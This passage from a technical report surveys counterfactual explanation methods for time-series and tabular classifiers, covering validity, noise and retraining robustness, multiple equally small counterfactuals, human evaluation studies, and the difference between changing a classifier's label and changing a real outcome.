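|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 99% | 0.82 | 44% | 0.081 |
| AB-CF | 100% | 0.95 | 64% | 0.099 |
| M-CELS | 35% | 0.35 | 1% | 0.008 |
| CONFETTI | 91% | 0.48 | 25% | 0.039 |
| TimeX++ | 98% | 0.98 | 31% | 0.152 |

CoMTE and AB-CF nearly always reached the target label, but they changed much of the table. M-CELS changed very little and usually failed to reach the target, succeeding only 10% of the time on brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset. These results are far worse than those in the *Info-CELS* comparison, where the label changed in at least 94% of cases even with a cut-off. The classifier may explain part of the difference, since M-CELS reached the target 55% of the time on the four-feature series when the classifier was a convolutional network.

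CONFETTI's average probability includes its failed counterfactuals. Even if those all had a probability of zero, the successful ones would average only about 0.52, just inside the target class. CONFETTI's validity was also lower than the perfect score it had in its own benchmark. One likely reason is that Zheng and colleagues requested counterfactuals for every possible target class, while CONFETTI normally targets the class with the nearest suitable example.

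TimeX++ changed fewer entries than CoMTE and AB-CF but made larger changes. Averaged over the whole table, its change was almost twice as large as CoMTE's. On heartbeat recordings, it altered only 8% of the entries but reached the target label 85% of the time, less often than every other method except M-CELS.

Zheng and colleagues ran the noise test on two of the artificial datasets, adding random values with a standard deviation of 1 to randomly chosen periods of each counterfactual. With noise in half the periods, more than 80% of TimeX++'s counterfactuals still had the target label. CoMTE's were about as stable, but CONFETTI's validity fell sharply. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to CONFETTI's low confidence.

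This test mainly measures how far a counterfactual lies inside its new class. A CONFETTI user can require a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.51, which would probably make its results more stable, so the comparison partly reflects the settings used. CoMTE's good result is also weak evidence about the quality of its explanations. One of the two datasets has a single feature, so CoMTE had to replace the whole series with a real example from the target class, and a real example would be expected to withstand noise.

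Zheng and colleagues also argue that limiting changes to selected entries prevents adversarial results. This limit rules out faint noise spread over the whole table, but a network can be oversensitive to the selected entries too, so the rounding test is still worth running.

### Retraining the classifier

A counterfactual can also stop working when someone replaces the classifier. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) separates this problem from noise in the input, from people carrying out the suggested change imprecisely, and from model multiplicity, where several equally good classifiers exist at the same time and may disagree.

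Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how often counterfactuals survive such a replacement. They used small neural networks and four tabular datasets, including medical and credit data. They made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including a new random start, a new sample of the training data, a different architecture and small random shifts in the weights. They ran the same counterfactuals through all the altered networks.

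On the breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method stayed valid after small shifts in the weights, but only 50% did after retraining from a new random start. Across the datasets, a new start changed fewer than 5% of the networks' predictions on average. The counterfactuals failed far more often because the search stops as soon as the label changes. This leaves them closer to the class boundary than most ordinary inputs, so they are more likely to change label when retraining moves the boundary slightly.

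A guarantee against one kind of change may not help with another. The APΔS method is designed to withstand small shifts in the weights, and 94% of its counterfactuals did so on the same data, but only 11% survived a new random start. With RobX, the most stable method, at least 99.4% of counterfactuals survived each kind of change, but at its strictest setting they were also the furthest from the original input on every dataset.

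A survival rate leaves out failed searches because it counts only counterfactuals that were valid before the network changed. On wine-quality data, only 72.8% of the results from a method called ROAR-LIME were valid before the change, and 93.1% of those stayed valid afterward. Multiplying the two gives 67.8%, the share of requests that ended with a counterfactual that still worked.

These figures come from small networks and ordinary tables, so the rates for time series may differ. The test is still to retrain the classifier about ten times with different random starts and count how many versions give the changed table its target label. Each version should also classify the original table, since a version that already labels it "normal" can't be used to test the change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Forel and colleagues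 for random forests, which searches for counterfactuals that have a given probability of remaining valid after retraining.

A counterfactual that fails after the classifier is retrained can still correctly explain a past decision, because the earlier classifier made that decision. But the failure does undermine advice that someone will act on next year, and any claim that the reading matters in general.

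### When several counterfactuals are equally small

Rerunning the search with other random starts, or from another real example, may produce a different counterfactual. If the sizes of the changes vary widely between runs, some of the searches probably stopped too early and need more starts. If the sizes are nearly equal, the classifier may have several nearest alternatives.

Several equally small counterfactuals commonly exist because a table has many entries and the score only has to move in one direction. Readings in different periods also often have equal influence, as in the pump example. If ten readings have the same weight, and lowering any two by the largest realistic amount is just enough to change the label, there are 45 equally small counterfactuals. A program that prints one pair doesn't show that the other 44 exist. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026)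 reaches the related general conclusion that necessary reasons for a decision may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous.

The most useful thing to report is the rule behind the alternatives, here "any two of these ten readings". If there is no simple rule, the report should list the different smallest sets found and how many searches found them. It should also give the distance measure and the limits on each feature, because changing either can break the tie. The list should include slightly larger counterfactuals, perhaps within 10% of the smallest, because the weighting of degrees against millimetres per second is rarely exact enough to rule them out.

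*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that counting how often each entry appears in counterfactuals doesn't distinguish a superfluous change from a necessary one, or from one that works only as part of a set. In version B of the pump example, a search that always lowers both readings would give each a count of 100%, although neither change is necessary. If needless changes were first removed in random order, each count would be about 50%. These counts still wouldn't show that the two changes are alternatives, so the sets themselves need to be reported.

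### Testing explanations with readers

A technically correct counterfactual may still mislead its reader. For GenFacts, Seifi and colleagues recorded diagonal swipes that fall between the gestures the classifier knows, such as when a person meant to swipe right but moved up and to the right. Five evaluators judged whether each counterfactual clearly corrected the movement and showed how to adjust it. They rated 90.4% of GenFacts' counterfactuals interpretable, compared with 38.6% of CoMTE's and 5.5% of Multi-SpaCE's.

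Multi-SpaCE's result is notable because most of its counterfactuals had counted as plausible. Seifi and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone isn't enough, and that methods that copy pieces or minimise the number of changes often produce broken movements that people can't interpret. The problem is easy to see in handwriting, which they also used. In one example, the classifier read an "h" as a "w", and GenFacts redrew the whole letter as a clear "h".

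The gap between the methods is large, but five people is a very small sample. The question also favoured complete, smooth movements, because the evaluators had to say how someone should move differently. An engineer looking for the reading that triggered an alarm might still find one changed value more useful. GenFacts starts its search from an average of similar examples in the target class, so it can change much more than is needed to change the classifier's prediction.

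Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactuals from datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard scores, including sparsity and distance. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining more scores didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. But all the counterfactuals came from a single method, and their average ratings were close together, which makes correlations harder to find. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

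Few studies compare counterfactuals with heatmaps directly. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists viewed a network's predictions with traditional attribution maps and with counterfactuals, which were shown as animations between the original and changed images. Counterfactuals raised the radiologists' confidence by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01) when the network correctly found a disease. When the network reported a disease that wasn't there, the rise was 0.04 points (p = 0.57), too small to distinguish from chance.

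This favours counterfactuals only slightly. The gain was about a sixth of the standard deviation, and it may not hold for other radiologists. Ideally, an explanation would also lower confidence in wrong predictions, but there was no sign of that. The counterfactual display also included a heatmap of the changes, so the study compared an attribution map with an animation plus another kind of map.

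Other studies cover only part of the question. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heatmaps helped people predict an image classifier's output, but participants were right only 60.7% of the time, and the study had no counterfactual group. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones and were more satisfied with them, but the study didn't compare either with a heatmap. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison in which counterfactuals did well, arguing that the participants' unusual training task probably put the other methods at a disadvantage.

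None of these studies compared the two kinds of explanation on time series, where heatmaps may be at their weakest. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, note that even experts find heatmaps of such data hard to interpret. The colour can hide the line it is meant to explain, and highly relevant periods often appear next to irrelevant ones for no obvious reason.

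A small local test is worthwhile. One group of engineers gets maps and another gets counterfactuals for the same decisions, and both groups predict how the classifier will label some altered tables. Their accuracy measures understanding more directly than their satisfaction does. Including a third group that gets no explanation would show whether either kind helps.

### Changing the label and changing the outcome

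Lowering the vibration reading from 6 to 1.5 changes the pump's label to "normal". Putting foam under the sensor might do the same, but the pump would still be faulty. A counterfactual describes only what the classifier would do with different numbers, not what would happen to the pump if someone changed its condition.

Changing an input can change the classifier's prediction without changing the real outcome, especially when the classifier relies on a symptom. If a worn bearing causes both the vibration and a later breakdown, damping the vibration won't prevent the breakdown, even though the vibration can be excellent evidence of a fault. Replacing the bearing would prevent it, but would also change the temperature and other readings, so the new readings might look quite unlike the counterfactual.

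Barocas and colleagues list several assumptions behind using counterfactual explanations as advice. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action someone can take. A loan applicant told to have 2,000 more in savings could borrow the money, but that would also raise the applicant's debts. Another is that the features matter only to the decision at hand, but changing one may affect other parts of a person's life.

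Another check is whether the classifier is monotonic, meaning that more of a helpful change never hurts. This is easy to test by continuing the change past the counterfactual. If a vibration of 1.5 gives "normal" but a vibration of 0 gives "pump switched off", "reduce the vibration" is misleading advice, and the explanation should give the range that produces "normal".

Testing the effect on the pump itself takes an experiment or a reliable model of how the pump works. An engineer could replace the bearing, record a new table to see whether the label changes, and then watch whether the pump keeps running. If the label returns to "normal" but the pump still breaks down, the repair has changed the measurements the classifier uses without fixing the fault.
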